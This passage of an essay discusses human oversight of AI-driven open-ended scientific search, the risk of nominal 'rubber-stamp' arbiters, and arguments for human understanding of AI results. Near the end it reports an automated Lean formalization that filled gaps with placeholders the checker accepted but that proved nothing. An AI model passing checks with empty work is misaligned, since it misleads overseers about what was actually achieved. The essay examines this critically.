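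The safety reply is strongest for artifacts that can act, such as an agent that rewrites its own instructions. It is weaker for theorems, because a proof that nobody can read may still be harmless. Understanding also doesn't guarantee safety, since a chemist may fully understand a nerve agent. An arbiter could therefore set different standards for storing an artifact, letting the program build on it in isolation, and using it in the outside world. If a line of search is stopped, the program can archive it until people have learned enough to judge it, rather than delete it.

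Caution still has drawbacks, and patients may be among those harmed if the search would have led to a cure. Laboratories are also under pressure to remove the human arbiter, because one that waits for people to understand each step will fall behind one that does not. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that do open-ended science, is a mild example. Its developers consider it essential to score agents without a person grading each case, so that evaluation can keep pace with research systems that improve themselves, though they plan to compare the automatic scores with those of human experts. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that a scientist's role can already shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

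A laboratory could respond to this pressure by keeping the arbiter in name only. A person who approves thousands of artifacts without reading them does not make the search safer, and others may wrongly assume that someone is checking. If the rules require a person to understand every artifact, and nobody can, arbiters will probably approve artifacts they don't understand.

### Whether anyone needs to understand the results

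Several writers in 2026 considered whether people need to understand AI discoveries. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that if AI systems develop mathematics they cannot explain to people, attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress." They add that a theory can be useful even when it is wrong. Ancient and medieval scholars such as Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham described the bending of light with some numerical success, even though they held false beliefs about how vision works.

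Shalyt and colleagues nevertheless favor understanding. People have more trouble supervising a model that predicts without explaining, and cannot easily tell where its predictions will fail. Scientists can also attack and replace the claims in a theory, whereas they can only retrain an opaque predictor that fails. Even if researchers could guarantee accuracy by other means, Shalyt and colleagues think people would need explanations to guide AI toward discoveries it has not yet made.

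Heidari and Mohseni make a fuller case, while assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists. They imagine an oracle that, like Rav's PYTHIAGORA, gives correct answers without reasons, but on any subject. They say people should use its answers, but nobody could explain why a vaccine works or carry on if the oracle disappeared. They value understanding for its own sake, because a society needs it to govern itself, and because it lets people notice and correct failures, including the AI's. They argue that this last reason applies even to a very accurate AI, because accuracy so far does not guarantee accuracy in new areas. This is especially relevant to an open-ended search, which keeps moving into new areas.

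Heidari and Mohseni address the objection that insisting on understanding could delay a cure and lead to deaths. They would let doctors use a treatment as soon as trials show that it works. Scientists would record it as "verified" and call it "understood" only when people can explain, defend and challenge the finding. Heidari and Mohseni also want papers to state whether anyone can explain an AI's result, and later papers to disclose when they rely on an unexplained one. They want funders to pay for the work of explanation, starting with findings that many others depend on or whose failure would do the most damage. In an emergency, they would let researchers skip understanding, but only if the stakes were exceptional and a democratic process had approved it, among other conditions. They acknowledge that explaining results that already work takes resources away from finding new ones.

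These rules would let a search build on artifacts that nobody understands yet, so even committed defenders of understanding do not want arbiters to discard such artifacts. But the labels would become less informative as the search went on. If each step independently has a one-in-five chance of having no explanation, 89 percent of ten-step lines will contain at least one unexplained step. Nearly every advanced artifact would then carry the same warning, and people would have to decide which steps to explain first.

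Heidari and Mohseni also want people to keep control over which questions science pursues. Even if an AI could predict an election perfectly, they argue, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They want a named researcher to endorse each research question for reasons that researcher can state. This requirement is hard to apply to stepping stones, whose value nobody can explain in advance. However, a researcher could give reasons for running a search and keeping a varied archive without justifying every artifact in it.

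Park is concerned less with individual results than with the supply of people who can judge them. "A proof is a product," he writes. "Understanding is a capacity." He describes an automated attempt to formalize the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in Lean. The software library lacked some of the necessary mathematics, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that the checker accepted but that proved nothing. Someone has to know the mathematics to see that such a formalization is empty. Society therefore has to keep training mathematicians even if machines find most of the proofs, but it doesn't follow that every proof has to wait until a mathematician understands it.
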